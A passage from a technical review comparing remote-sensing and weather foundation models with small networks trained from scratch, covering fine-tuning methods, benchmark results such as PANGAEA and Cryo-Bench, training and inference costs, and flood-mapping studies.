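| LoRA, rank 16 | 5.5 million added | 11.0 GB | 90.0 | 77.5 | 68.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 304 million | 15.1 GB | 90.1 | 80.6 | 68.1 |
| U-Net from scratch | not applicable | not reported | 90.8 | 81.8 | 66.3 |

LoRA matched full fine-tuning on average and used 27 per cent less memory. The U-Net trained from scratch was less than two points behind on average, partly because it had a better decoder, and it scored highest on the flood and cashew datasets. The cashew result is uncertain because the test set has 50 images from two locations and the U-Net's score varied by 6.7 points between runs.

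The main argument for LoRA, apart from memory, is that full fine-tuning can overwrite useful pretrained features. Some evidence supports this. Marti Escofet and colleagues tested models on floods in Bolivia, a country they had kept out of the training data. Prithvi scored 87.6 with LoRA and 82.1 after full fine-tuning, though the U-Net scored 87.8. Shibli and colleagues found a larger effect on burned areas. They trained on fires from 2017 to 2020 and tested on later fires in boreal forest and tundra, where Prithvi's intersection over union was 69.4 after full fine-tuning, 72.0 with only the decoder trained and 78.8 with LoRA. But they used the same learning rate for all three methods, and a rate that suits a new decoder can be too high for pretrained weights, which may account for part of the gap.

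### Adding new variables to a weather model

Users of weather models often want a variable that the model has never received or predicted. Lehmann and colleagues extended Aurora to precipitation, runoff, soil moisture and potential evaporation (how much water would evaporate if the supply were unlimited). They gave each new variable one linear layer to feed it into the encoder and another to read out its forecast. They then fine-tuned all 1.3 billion weights with a loss that covered old and new variables together.

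The solution that takes less compute leaves Aurora's input unchanged. Lehmann and colleagues froze Aurora and trained a separate decoder of about 300,000 weights for each new variable. Each decoder has a few fully connected layers, which take the features that Aurora's processor has computed for a patch of 4 by 4 grid points and return the new variable at those 16 points. They trained both versions on about 17,000 atmospheric states from 2002 to 2014 and tested them on six-hour forecasts throughout 2020.

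| Variable | RMSE, small decoder | RMSE, full fine-tuning | Correlation, small decoder | Correlation, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential evaporation (mm) | 0.177 | 0.079 | 0.958 | 0.992 |
| Runoff (mm) | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.420 | 0.559 |
| Soil moisture (m) | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Precipitation (mm) | 1.40 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The decoders trained about twice as fast as full fine-tuning (0.34 samples per second against 0.16) and needed 65 gigabytes of GPU memory instead of 99, but full fine-tuning was more accurate on every variable. Lehmann and colleagues attribute the decoders' results to what Aurora learned in pretraining. Potential evaporation depends mostly on wind, air temperature and pressure, all of which Aurora forecasts. Runoff in Siberia's Ob basin depends largely on melting snow, which the fine-tuned model could predict but the decoder could not.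 The decoders also failed on total water storage, which includes groundwater.

The eleven-fold gap on soil moisture probably also reflects a difference in inputs. The fully fine-tuned model receives the current soil moisture, which hardly changes in six hours, so it can come close to the right answer by repeating that value. The decoder has to infer soil moisture from the air above it. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of training more weights with the benefit of having more information. The decoder does have a practical advantage, since it can run where nobody has a current measurement of the new variable.

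Comparisons with other models are hard to interpret. The precipitation decoder was trained on MSWEP, a dataset that blends rain gauges, satellites and reanalysis. Scored against MSWEP, it had a lower error (1.40 mm) than two task-specific AI forecasting models, GraphCast (1.50 mm) and FuXi (1.42 mm). Scored against ERA5, its error was 1.69 mm, while theirs were both 0.83 mm. GraphCast and FuXi were not trained to predict MSWEP, so each model did better against the reference closer to its own training data. For surface energy, Lehmann and colleagues compared the decoders with ACE2, a climate model trained on those variables from the start. The decoders came close to ACE2 on heat fluxes and thermal radiation but did worse on sunlight at the surface.

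The study has no control for pretraining, such as the same network trained from scratch or a small network that receives wind, temperature and pressure directly. If three ordinary weather fields nearly determine potential evaporation, for example, a small network might predict it well without a foundation model. The experiment therefore does not settle Lehmann and colleagues' doubt about the value of pretraining. It does show that Aurora's features contain usable information about variables it was not trained on, and that extracting this information takes less compute than retraining Aurora.

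### Choosing which weights to train

Cao and colleagues argue that standard methods such as LoRA suit weather models badly, because weather tasks differ so much in their variables, resolution and region. Their alternative, WeatherPEFT, has two parts. Small added networks process the weights of the encoder's first layer, which depend on the task's variables and grid, and turn them into 20 extra tokens that accompany the data through the model. The training program also picks which pretrained weights to update. For each weight θ it estimates

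F(θ) = average over examples of (∂ log *P*(correct output | input) / ∂θ)²

A large F means that a small change to θ would noticeably change the prediction. The program updates only the weights with the highest F. It adds a random term to F that fades during training, so that the selection does not depend only on noise in the first steps.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on Aurora with three tasks. Downscaling converts global maps of 68 variables at once from a 5.6-degree to a 1.4-degree grid. Post-processing corrects the spread and bias of ten-member ensemble forecasts. The third task is to forecast six-hour rainfall over China 12 to 36 hours ahead. The table shows one error measure for each task, and lower is better.

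| Method | Share of backbone trained | Downscaling, temperature RMSE (°C) | Post-processing, temperature CRPS (°C) | Rainfall at 12 hours, SEEPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora from scratch | all | 1.227 | 0.619 | 0.470 |
| Linear probe | none | 1.291 | 0.649 | 0.581 |
| LoRA | 0.3% | 1.190 | 0.637 | 0.495 |
| WeatherPEFT | 0.3% | 1.119 | 0.618 | 0.368 |
| WeatherPEFT | 4% | 0.916 | 0.601 | 0.302 |
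| Full fine-tuning | all | 0.906 | 0.604 | 0.304 |

CRPS compares a whole forecast distribution with what happened, and SEEPS penalises a forecast for confusing dry, light-rain and heavy-rain conditions. When WeatherPEFT trained 0.3 per cent of the weights, it did better than LoRA, but its errors on downscaling and rainfall were still more than 20 per cent higher than those of full fine-tuning. When it trained 4 per cent, or about 52 million weights, it matched full fine-tuning.

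In the rainfall column, the benefit of pretraining also depends on how the model is adapted. Full fine-tuning cut the error by a third compared with training the same network from scratch. LoRA, with the same pretrained weights, did worse than training from scratch and worse than a U-Net with 20 million weights (0.467). Pretraining helped much less in post-processing. For the height of the 500-hPa pressure level, a smaller network with ClimaX's design, trained from scratch, even beat the fully fine-tuned Aurora, with a CRPS of 72.9 against 73.8.

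Updating only a share of the weights does not reduce computation in proportion, because the program has to rank the weights first, which requires computing gradients even for those it will not update. The selection can also change from step to step, so training may alter more weights in total than the stated share.

Low-rank methods sometimes beat full fine-tuning on weather as well. In *PROLA*, Yoon, Bae and colleagues (2026) adapted Aurora to produce finer hourly maps for the next six hours from two coarse states six hours apart. PROLA is a variant of LoRA that starts half of the correction from the strongest directions in the pretrained weight matrix and keeps the other half outside them. At six hours, its error in 500-hPa geopotential was 72 m²/s², against 79 for ordinary LoRA, 107 for full fine-tuning and 144 for training only the small output networks. Full fine-tuning was better on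 near-surface wind, with an error of 1.14 m/s for the eastward component against PROLA's 1.24 m/s. Yoon and colleagues suggest that limiting the update protects the model from overfitting. In Cao and colleagues' downscaling test, however, full fine-tuning beat LoRA on the same pressure level (36 against 50), so neither method is reliably better. Both groups adapted the model once, whereas *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate* (2026) covers continual updating.

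### Is adaptation faster?

According to *FlowDA* (2026), which adapts Aurora to data assimilation, users can fine-tune a pretrained model "with significantly lower training cost". *Geospatial Foundation Models to Enable Progress on Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) makes a similar case for satellite models, arguing that they converge faster and use less energy than conventional networks. However, it compares training a decoder on a pretrained model with training an entire conventional network, which leaves out the energy used for pretraining.

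Papers often support such claims with the number of trained weights, but that number is a poor guide to training time. To update a LoRA matrix in the first layer, the training program has to pass the error signal back through every later layer, frozen or not. *TerraNova* (2026) attached new variables to a frozen model on a laptop, training between 256 and 25.7 million weights. With the same number of labels, the training times differed by only a few seconds. Marti Escofet and colleagues likewise found that LoRA took about as long as full fine-tuning on Prithvi, although they think larger batches would make it faster. Their linear probes were unexpectedly slow because they needed many passes through the data. Clay took more than twice as long as the first Prithvi model, which has about as many weights, because Clay's smaller patches produce four times as many tokens.

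The memory needed for training does not closely follow the number of weights either, because training has to store each layer's intermediate results. GraphCast has only 37 million weights, but Environment Canada, cited by Cao and colleagues, found it "effectively impossible" to fine-tune the whole model on its own machines for lack of GPU memory.

Training the decoders in Lehmann and colleagues' study requires no backward pass through Aurora, but the frozen model still has to process every sample. That is presumably why training about a thousandth as many weights only doubled the speed.

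| Study | What the researchers timed | Compared with | Pretraining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmann and colleagues | Small decoders on frozen Aurora, twice as fast | Full fine-tuning | Left out |
| Cao and colleagues | WeatherPEFT, 1.3 to 5.6 hours per task | LoRA (8 to 16% faster) and one similar method | Listed separately |
| Marti Escofet and colleagues | LoRA on satellite models, no clear saving | Full fine-tuning and linear probes | Left out |
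| *TerraNova* | New variables, seconds to minutes on a laptop | Other ways of adapting the same model | Reported: 327 GPU-hours |

These timings mostly compare ways of adapting a foundation model, so they are useful to someone who has already decided to use one. They do not show that adaptation is faster than training a small task-specific network, which is what developers claim.

Pretraining breaks even after *P*/(*b* − *a*) tasks, where *P* is the GPU-hours spent on pretraining, *a* is the GPU-hours needed to adapt the model to one task, and *b* is the GPU-hours needed to train a task-specific model instead. Aurora's main pretraining run took roughly 13,800 GPU-hours. If Lehmann and colleagues' speeds are per GPU, ten passes over their data took about 140 GPU-hours with the small decoders and 295 with full fine-tuning. FourCastNet, an early AI forecasting model, trained for 16 hours on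 64 GPUs, or about 1,000 GPU-hours. Using the small-decoder figure for *a* and FourCastNet's for *b*, and ignoring differences between types of GPU, Aurora's pretraining breaks even after about 16 tasks. The largest Prithvi model took 58,000 GPU-hours to pretrain. Even if adapting it took no GPU time, it would need 58,000 tasks to break even with a U-Net that trains in one GPU-hour.

*P* itself is uncertain. *OlmoEarth v1.2* (2026) reports that pretraining the base version of its predecessor, a satellite model, took about 3,000 GPU-hours. *UniverSat* (2026) reports 240 GPU-hours for pretraining its own model once and about 30,000 for the whole project, including preliminary experiments and tests of alternative designs. A figure for the final run alone can understate the compute used in development by a factor of more than 100.

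Even a model with free weights costs money to run. When *OlmoEarth*'s developers make maps of large areas, running the model accounts for 98 per cent of the computing cost. Foundation models are usually larger than task-specific ones. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models Against a Supervised Baseline* (2025), a study of Alpine habitats, two U-Nets had 28 and 33 million weights, while TerraMind had 102 million and Prithvi 324 million, decoders included. *Analemma ∞* (2026), a benchmark of models that process a year of satellite images, measures the computation needed to run each model and excludes pretraining because it happens only once. A small network trained from scratch on monthly images needed about 4 million arithmetic operations per pixel per year of input, and no other model scored higher with less computation. Four configurations of foundation models scored higher but needed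 a hundred to a thousand times as many operations.

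## Benchmarks against networks trained from scratch

A foundation model usually costs more to run than a small network, so it needs to produce better maps to justify the expense. Marti Escofet and colleagues found that a U-Net trained from scratch scored less than two points below a fine-tuned Prithvi, but they tested only five datasets. Larger benchmarks use the same procedure to test many models on many tasks, and a few of these benchmarks include a U-Net.

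### PANGAEA

*PANGAEA* (Marsocci, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve pretrained networks on eleven datasets, from floods and burn scars to oil slicks, crop types and building damage, with pixels from under a metre to 30 metres wide. It froze every encoder and trained a UPerNet decoder on top, which combines features from four of the encoder's layers into a map. Each decoder trained for 80 passes through the labelled data at a learning rate of 0.0001. If a dataset lacked a band that an encoder expected, *PANGAEA* filled it with zeros, and it dropped any band that the encoder could not accept.

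The baselines were a U-Net with 14.8 million weights and a vision transformer with 125 million, both trained from scratch on all available bands. Most decoders had between 31 and 47 million weights, so even the "frozen" runs trained two to three times as many weights as the U-Net has. Marsocci and colleagues then repeated the experiments with 50 and 10 per cent of the labels, keeping the mix of classes the same.

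The table compares the U-Net with whichever of the twelve pretrained networks did best on each dataset. Scores are mIoU, except for forest biomass, where they are errors, so lower is better. S12-DINO and S12-Data2Vec belong to a family of four transformers pretrained on the same Sentinel images by different methods.

| Task | U-Net, all labels | Best pretrained, all labels | U-Net, 10% | Best pretrained, 10% |
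|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars, United States | 84.5 | 83.6 (Prithvi) | 79.5 | 83.4 (SpectralGPT) |
| Floods | 91.4 | 90.9 (CROMA) | 88.6 | 87.2 (CROMA) |
| Field boundaries, Southeast Asia | 46.3 | 27.2 (GFM-Swin) | 34.8 | 38.5 (CROMA) |
| Marine pollution | 54.8 | 67.6 (CROMA) | 24.3 | 32.4 (CROMA) |
| Crops, France | 31.6 | 36.2 (S12-DINO) | 29.5 | 36.6 (S12-DINO) |
| Crops, South Sudan | 47.6 | 54.0 (S12-Data2Vec) | 13.9 | 38.4 (S12-DINO) |
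| Building damage | 58.7 | 60.7 (Scale-MAE) | 46.8 | 56.1 (Scale-MAE) |
| Land cover, China | 60.5 | 69.2 (RemoteCLIP) | 52.6 | 56.2 (RemoteCLIP) |
| Land cover, global | 39.5 | 39.3 (DOFA) | 35.6 | 39.2 (DOFA) |
| Urban growth | 62.1 | 63.0 (Scale-MAE) | 46.1 | 49.8 (SatlasNet) |
| Forest biomass, Finland (error) | 35.7 | 36.1 (SpectralGPT) | 40.4 | 39.4 (SpectralGPT) |

When all the labels were used, the U-Net came first on five datasets. It averaged 57.7 over the ten mIoU tasks, compared with 55.1 for CROMA, the best pretrained network. The transformer trained from scratch averaged 54.5, higher than eleven of the twelve pretrained networks.

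With a tenth of the labels, the best pretrained network for each dataset beat the U-Net in ten of eleven cases. This overstates the benefit to a user, because those ten wins are split among seven networks and nobody would know beforehand which one to pick. CROMA, the strongest single model at this label count, is a better guide. It beat the U-Net on six datasets, up from three with all the labels, and averaged 46.6 against the U-Net's 45.2. No other pretrained network beat the U-Net on average.

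CROMA's lead depends on the South Sudan crop dataset, where the U-Net's score fell from 47.6 to 13.9. Without that dataset, the U-Net leads again, by 48.6 to 47.7. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Hamon, Adorni and Pham, 2026) dropped the same dataset from its comparison because scores varied too much between runs to tell models apart. PANGAEA's field-boundary scores look unstable too. CROMA scored 25.7 with all the labels and 38.5 with a tenth of them, but having less training data should not raise a model's score by 13 points. The full training set has only 43 scenes, so a tenth is about four.

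### Multispectral tasks and high-resolution tasks

Three of the pretrained networks, RemoteCLIP, Scale-MAE and GFM-Swin, learned from high-resolution colour images taken from aircraft or satellites. On Chinese land cover, at a resolution of about 4 metres, they scored 67.2 to 69.2, compared with 60.5 for the U-Net and 33 to 53 for the other nine pretrained networks. On floods they scored 73 to 74, compared with 91.4 for the U-Net. They accept only red, green and blue, so they did not receive the near-infrared band, in which water stands out.

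Marsocci and colleagues also tested whether networks pretrained on coarse images would do better on the Chinese scenes if the scenes were shrunk to the resolution of their pretraining images. CROMA's score fell from 51.8 to 21.1, because losing detail mattered far more than matching the scale.

When the Chinese training and test scenes came from different parts of the country, the U-Net's score fell from 60.5 to 30.1 and RemoteCLIP's from 69.2 to 36.5. RemoteCLIP, Scale-MAE and GFM-Swin still scored higher than the U-Net, but mostly because they had started higher. They lost 47 to 48 per cent of their scores, compared with 50 per cent for the U-Net and up to 67 per cent for the networks pretrained on coarser images. Pretraining on a broad archive barely reduced the drop in this test, though five minor classes were missing from the new regions, which also lowers scores.

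The division between the two kinds of task also appears with models newer than those PANGAEA first tested. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, found that geospatial models do best on multispectral tasks, while general vision models are competitive on high-resolution ones. Hamon and colleagues saw the same pattern with two newer models on nine of PANGAEA's tasks. TerraMind's large version averaged about 65.3 on the five multispectral tasks, compared with an average of 61.7 for the U-Net's published scores. DINOv3, a general vision model, averaged 59.2 on the four high-resolution tasks, compared with 55.2 for the U-Net.

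Hamon and colleagues then trained one network to imitate TerraMind's features on multispectral images and DINOv3's on sharp colour images. It averaged 62.5 over the nine tasks, 3.7 points above the U-Net. They took the U-Net's score from the original benchmark but reran the leading pretrained models, and their reruns of CROMA and TerraMind scored slightly below the published figures. The true lead over the U-Net may therefore be a little larger.

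Ouaknine and Rolnick (2026), in *Towards Consistent Geospatial Representations*, did retrain the U-Net, running it and five frozen models three times each on nine of the datasets. The U-Net averaged 54.7, about level with CROMA and DOFA (both 54.8) and behind TerraMind's large version (57.1), while Prithvi and Scale-MAE scored lower. The field-boundary dataset again strongly affected the result, since the U-Net scored 45.4 on it and no frozen model passed 27.6. Without that dataset, TerraMind averages 60.8, CROMA and DOFA 58.2 each, and the U-Net 55.8.

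The smallest dataset favours the network without pretraining, which is odd because pretraining is supposed to help when labels are scarce. One reason may be that 43 scenes of 496 by 496 pixels still contain more than 10 million pixels. Another is that field boundaries are often one or two pixels wide, and a transformer's 16-pixel patches can lose them, whereas a U-Net passes full-resolution detail directly to its output. But Hamon and colleagues obtained 45.1 on this dataset from the better of their two frozen models, so the gap may come more from differences in setup than from either of these causes.

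The U-Net was also at a disadvantage on crop tasks, which need images from several dates. The frozen models had a small attention module that learns to combine the dates, while the U-Net had to treat them as extra bands of one image. In Ouaknine and Rolnick's runs on French crops, the U-Net scored 28.6 and TerraMind scored 42.5. A practitioner would compare TerraMind with a network designed for time series, such as U-TAE, which beat a frozen CROMA in Castiglioni and colleagues' study.

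### A comparison without a U-Net

The choice of baseline matters a good deal, as can be seen from a dataset used in both PANGAEA and another benchmark. *Geospatial Foundation Models to Enable Progress on Sustainable Development Goals* compares ten frozen models on 16 tasks, one for each of the first 16 United Nations goals. The tasks include finding solar farms, mapping settlements without electricity and estimating household wealth in Africa. The baselines, both trained from scratch, are a vision transformer and ResNet-50, a convolutional network originally designed to classify photographs, and do not include a U-Net.

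The tasks include the burn scars from PANGAEA, where no frozen model beat the U-Net with all the labels. Here all ten pretrained models beat both baselines, with mean F1 scores (which balance missed pixels against false alarms) between 84.6 and 91.7, compared with 81.1 for ResNet-50 and 79.2 for the transformer. On floods, the pretrained models scored 87.0 to 89.6 and both baselines scored below 83. The pretrained models clearly beat general-purpose architectures trained from scratch, but a specialist would not choose either baseline for mapping every pixel.

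Even these baselines occasionally beat every pretrained model. ResNet-50 was best at detecting industrial smoke plumes (95.9 against 95.0 for the closest pretrained model) and narrowly best at identifying war damage in Gaza. For child mortality in African survey areas, every model's error fell between 34.7 and 35.0 deaths per 1,000 children, and the two baselines beat six of the ten pretrained models. Satellite images probably contain too little information about child mortality for any network to stand out.

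### Cryo-Bench: six ice datasets

*Cryo-Bench* (Kaushik, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) applied PANGAEA's procedure to frozen landscapes, which are scarce in or missing from most pretraining archives. The six datasets cover rock debris on glaciers, glacial lakes (in two versions), Arctic sea ice, the fronts where glaciers break off into the sea, and the extent of Antarctic ice shelves. The last three contain only radar images. The study includes thirteen foundation models, among them TerraMind, and the two baselines from PANGAEA.

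| Model | Frozen encoder, all labels | Fine-tuned, fixed learning rate | Fine-tuned, chosen learning rate | Frozen encoder, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraMind | 67.9 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 61.1 |
| RemoteCLIP | 67.8 | 53.4 | 68.0 | 63.1 |
| DOFA | 67.2 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 63.4 |
| GFM-Swin | 66.5 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| Scale-MAE | 65.8 | 61.9 | 69.3 | 60.8 |
| SatlasNet | 58.7 | 67.9 | 67.8 | 53.3 |
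| U-Net from scratch | 69.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 59.7 |

With frozen encoders and all the labels, the U-Net averaged 69.31 and TerraMind 67.86. Kaushik and colleagues resampled the test scenes with replacement 2,000 times, and the U-Net led by 0.94 to 1.98 points in 95 per cent of the samples. This interval reflects variation in the test scenes but not between training runs, because they trained each model once. In Ouaknine and Rolnick's runs on other datasets, the U-Net's score on a single dataset typically varied by 0.2 to 3 points between runs, so repeating the training could noticeably shrink the 1.45-point gap.

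For a tile of 256 by 256 pixels, the U-Net needed 32 billion arithmetic operations and TerraMind needed 696 billion. The U-Net also received every band and the whole tile at once, while the foundation models processed windows of 120 to 224 pixels. For models built only for optical images, the researchers copied the radar channel into three colour bands, and models limited to three bands lost the terrain layers. This comparison is fair for choosing a tool, since a small network's ability to accept any input is a real advantage, but it is not a fair measure of the value of pretraining.

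The average scores hide differences between datasets and ice types. The U-Net, TerraMind and DOFA each came first on two of the six datasets. On glacier debris, all fifteen networks scored within 4.1 points of one another. On sea ice, TerraMind led by 6 points with a score of 33.3, but no model scored above 5.5 on any of the three rarest ice types, which matter for navigation. Weighting each ice type by its area would raise TerraMind's score to 64.6 and hide the low scores on the rare types.

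Pretraining on radar helped on the radar tasks, though not consistently. Models pretrained on radar averaged 6.5 points more than optical-only models on sea ice and 5.2 more on ice shelves, but only 1.9 more on glacier fronts. On glacier fronts, Scale-MAE, pretrained only on colour images, scored 58.2 with a frozen encoder, compared with 46.6 for TerraMind, whose pretraining included radar.

### The learning rate and the U-Net's score

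The fixed learning rate of 0.0001 was too high for most of the pretrained encoders. RemoteCLIP scored 14.4 points lower when fine-tuned at that rate than when left frozen. Kaushik and colleagues therefore trained every network, including the U-Net, at four rates from 0.01 to 0.00001 on each dataset, and chose the rate with the best validation score. Four models then scored higher than the U-Net's 69.31: TerraMind, GFM-Swin, DOFA and Scale-MAE, the last by 0.01 points.

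The U-Net's 69.31, however, is its score at the fixed rate. Its six results at the rates chosen on validation data average 67.68, and seven of the thirteen foundation models beat that. Tuning lowered the U-Net's average because of sea ice, where the validation set has 51 scenes and several classes are very rare. The rate that did best on those scenes cut the test score from 27.2 to 18.5. Tuning also lowered the foundation models' scores on sea ice, by 1.5 points on average.

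Kaushik and colleagues trust the fixed-rate result more for sea ice, so this comparison excludes that dataset. On the other five, tuned TerraMind averages 80.6 and the tuned U-Net 77.5. DOFA, GFM-Swin, Scale-MAE and CROMA also beat both of the U-Net's scores. The best model's lead of about 3 points is therefore reasonably secure on these datasets, although it is based on a single training run. Most of the foundation models did best at 0.00001, the lowest learning rate tested, so some might have improved further at a lower rate.

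### Retention

Five foundation models beat the U-Net when Kaushik and colleagues cut the labels to a tenth and kept the encoders frozen: DOFA, RemoteCLIP, GFM-Swin, TerraMind and Scale-MAE. Their leads ranged from 1.2 to 3.7 points. Kaushik and colleagues summarise the effect of losing labels as retention,

retention = score with 10% of the labels / score with all the labels

which averaged 92.5 per cent for the foundation models and was 86.1 per cent for the U-Net.

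A model can retain a larger share of its score than the U-Net and still finish below it. The U-Net kept 86.1 per cent of 69.31, or 59.7. A model that keeps 92.5 per cent has to start above 64.5 (59.7 / 0.925) to beat that. Five of the thirteen models started above 64.5, and they were the only ones that beat the U-Net. S12-DINO had the highest retention, 94.6 per cent, but it started at 57.6 and finished at 54.5, about five points below the U-Net.

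Retention is also inflated for weak models, because even a model that has learned nothing can score well above zero on mIoU. In the colour images of glacial lakes, water covers 1.9 per cent of the test pixels, so a map showing no lakes would score 98.1 on the background and 0 on the lakes, for an mIoU of 49. A network keeps those 49 points however few labels it receives. The table shows retention on this dataset before and after subtracting them.

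| Model | All labels | 10% of labels | Retention | Retention above the empty map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOFA | 92.6 | 88.2 | 95% | 90% |
| SpectralGPT | 70.9 | 65.7 | 93% | 76% |
| U-Net | 91.6 | 81.4 | 89% | 76% |

SpectralGPT's apparent advantage over the U-Net disappears, while DOFA's grows.

Sea ice also distorts the averages. Several weak models scored much higher on it with a tenth of the labels than with all of them (S12-DINO scored 23.7 and 12.7 respectively), which raises their retention. Without sea ice, average retention is 91.7 per cent for the foundation models and 88.4 for the U-Net, which halves the gap. The same five models still beat the U-Net at 10 per cent of the labels, and DOFA's lead is 4.5 points.

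A tenth of the labels amounts to about 50 tiles for glacier fronts and more than 4,000 for ice shelves. The U-Net's score dropped most on glacier fronts, from 59.8 to 36.5, while RemoteCLIP's only slipped from 56.6 to 55.0. That one dataset accounts for nearly all of RemoteCLIP's overall lead. But DOFA also led the U-Net by 8 points on ice shelves, where labels were plentiful. On glacier debris, with about 150 tiles, the U-Net still narrowly beat every other network.

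Part of the U-Net's collapse on small samples may come from too little training. The procedure sets training at 80 passes through the data, with eight tiles per step. That gives about 5,000 weight updates with 504 glacier-front tiles but only about 500 with 50 tiles, assuming the schedule stayed the same. In those 500 updates, a frozen model has to learn only its decoder, while the U-Net has to learn all its weights. The U-Net also collapsed on PANGAEA's South Sudan crop task, which shrinks to about 55 tiles. However, its score held up on floods with only 25 images, so a short schedule cannot be the whole explanation. Training for longer when labels are few would be a simple check, and it would probably help the U-Net more than the frozen models.

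### Whether freezing the encoder is unfair

Defenders of foundation models can reply that tests with frozen weights understate how well these models perform, as Kaiming He and colleagues found for masked autoencoders on photographs. Many satellite models are masked autoencoders, and a user with plenty of labels would normally fine-tune them.

Cryo-Bench supports the objection. All thirteen models did better when fine-tuned at their chosen learning rates than with frozen encoders, by 5.3 points on average. Models with the weakest frozen features, such as SatlasNet (9.2 points) and Prithvi (8.3), gained most. The five strongest gained between 0.2 and 3.6 points, which was still enough to move the U-Net out of first place. The frozen-encoder ranking was also a poor guide to the fine-tuned ranking, with a correlation of only 0.30 when all models were fine-tuned at the fixed rate.

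The evidence for fine-tuning is weaker in other benchmarks. Marsocci and colleagues fine-tuned the best and the worst frozen model on each PANGAEA dataset. On Chinese land cover, fine-tuning raised DOFA's score from about 43 to 63.7, above the U-Net's, but lowered RemoteCLIP's from 69.2 to 55.6, below the U-Net's. On burn scars, Prithvi scored 85.5 against the U-Net's 84.5, but the U-Net reached 85.7 after they tuned its learning rate. Their benchmark used standard settings, so the drops after fine-tuning may reflect the same excessive learning rate seen in Cryo-Bench. In the comparison built on the United Nations goals, training all the weights instead of only the decoder raised the ten models' flood scores by just 0.4 points on average.

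*Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (Pant, 2026) compares frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of Prithvi and TerraMind on mapping farm fields in six regions. Pant gave every version the same decoder, trained each one ten times, and measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random field pixel above a random non-field pixel. In 9 of the 12 combinations of region and model, the frozen and fine-tuned versions had statistically equivalent AUROC, to within 0.02. Fine-tuning clearly helped in Kenya, where fields cover about 0.1 per cent of the pixels.

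Freezing the encoder therefore hurts a model when its pretrained features suit the task badly, as on ice, but often makes little difference when they suit it well. The objection to freezing applies mainly to the results from training on all the labels. When labels are scarce, freezing leaves far fewer weights that can overfit, and neither PANGAEA nor Cryo-Bench tested whether fine-tuning the encoder on a tenth of the labels would help or hurt.

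Preparing the images wrongly can lower a frozen model's score as much as freezing does. PANGAEA rescales every band to a common average and spread. When Marsocci and colleagues skipped that step on the marine pollution task, S12-DINO's score rose from 49.4 to 62.3, which would have put it above the U-Net instead of below, while Scale-MAE's fell from 57.3 to 16.8. Kaushik and colleagues found that scaling sea-ice images with the wrong statistics changed scores by up to 14.9 points. They did not test any encoder with the scaling used in its own pretraining.

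Fine-tuning can also make a model less useful outside its training region. Pant trained models in each of the six regions and tested them in the other five, for 30 transfers. The U-Net trained from scratch did best across all 30. When he left out Kenya, frozen Prithvi and TerraMind both beat their fine-tuned counterparts, and he detected no difference in AUROC between frozen TerraMind and the U-Net.

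## Studies of single applications, with few labels and in new regions

A benchmark applies one procedure to every model and task, whereas someone making flood maps for a relief agency would choose the sensor, fine-tune the encoder and check the results on the kind of flood they expect. Studies of a single application come closer to this practice, and many test whether pretrained models need fewer labels and perform better in new regions. But each study covers only a few models and one or two datasets, and its result depends heavily on the choice of baseline, labels and training settings.

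### Flood maps from three sensors

The U-Net narrowly beat every foundation model in PANGAEA on the benchmark's flood dataset, Sen1Floods11. It also scored higher on that dataset than the newer TerraMind (91.42 against 90.78). Kaushik, Maurya and colleagues (2025) objected in *Assessing Geo-Foundational Models for Flood Inundation Mapping* that the foundation models had frozen encoders, and ran their own comparison on a different dataset, FloodPlanet.

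FloodPlanet covers 19 floods between 2017 and 2020. Annotators outlined the water by hand on 366 image tiles from PlanetScope, a commercial satellite fleet whose images have 3-metre pixels. The same outlines serve as labels for Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images taken within 72 hours. Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned all of Prithvi and DOFA but kept Clay's encoder frozen, which is Clay's default. The table gives mIoU on a random 15 per cent of the tiles.

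| Model | PlanetScope | Sentinel-2 | Sentinel-1 (radar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay, frozen encoder | 79 | 70 | 51 |
| DOFA, fine-tuned | 78 | 68 | 45 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0, fine-tuned | 75 | 64 | 57 |
| TransNorm (part transformer), from scratch | 67 | 64 | 42 |
| U-Net, from scratch | 62 | 67 | 35 |

The foundation models led by a wide margin on PlanetScope and radar, but on Sentinel-2 the U-Net beat Prithvi and came within 3 points of Clay. Prithvi did best on radar even though its pretraining data included no radar images. The researchers passed the two radar channels through the weights Prithvi had learned for blue and green light. Clay and DOFA were both pretrained on radar data, so pretraining on radar does not explain the ranking.

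The U-Net's score of 62 on PlanetScope looks too low. The original FloodPlanet paper reported a U-Net that averaged 69 on whole floods left out of its training data, which is usually a harder test than randomly selected tiles. The two test sets differ, but the gap suggests that the later U-Net was poorly tuned. Kaushik and colleagues used the same learning rate for every network, and only two images per training step so that the largest models would fit in memory. Many U-Nets contain batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages over the images in a step and works badly with so few images.

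Kaushik and colleagues also compared Clay with the older, stronger U-Net, holding out one flood at a time for testing. Clay averaged 73 and the U-Net 69. Clay scored higher on ten floods, the U-Net on eight, and they tied on one. Clay scored higher on all eight floods where the U-Net scored below 70, by as much as 27 points in Nigeria (81 against 54). On the other eleven, it scored higher on only two, by 1 and 2 points. Nigeria and Uzbekistan together account for about three-quarters of Clay's average lead.

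Some of this pattern would appear by chance, because the U-Net was just unlucky on some of the floods where it scored poorly. If the rest is real, pretraining mainly prevents the worst failures, which could matter more in an emergency than a better average. Clay's scores did vary less between floods, but the difference is smaller than the study reports. The study gives the U-Net a standard deviation of 22 points, but the 19 scores it lists have a standard deviation of about 16, compared with 10 for Clay.

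The study also trained the foundation models on very few images. With five PlanetScope tiles, Clay scored 64, DOFA 35 and Prithvi 24. With two tiles, they scored 58, 17 and 15. On Sentinel-2, Clay led with five images (59, against 47 for Prithvi and 46 for DOFA), but DOFA led with two. Five PlanetScope tiles contain more than 5 million labelled pixels, so the training data covers few places but many pixels. The number of places probably matters more to an annotator who has to find usable scenes.

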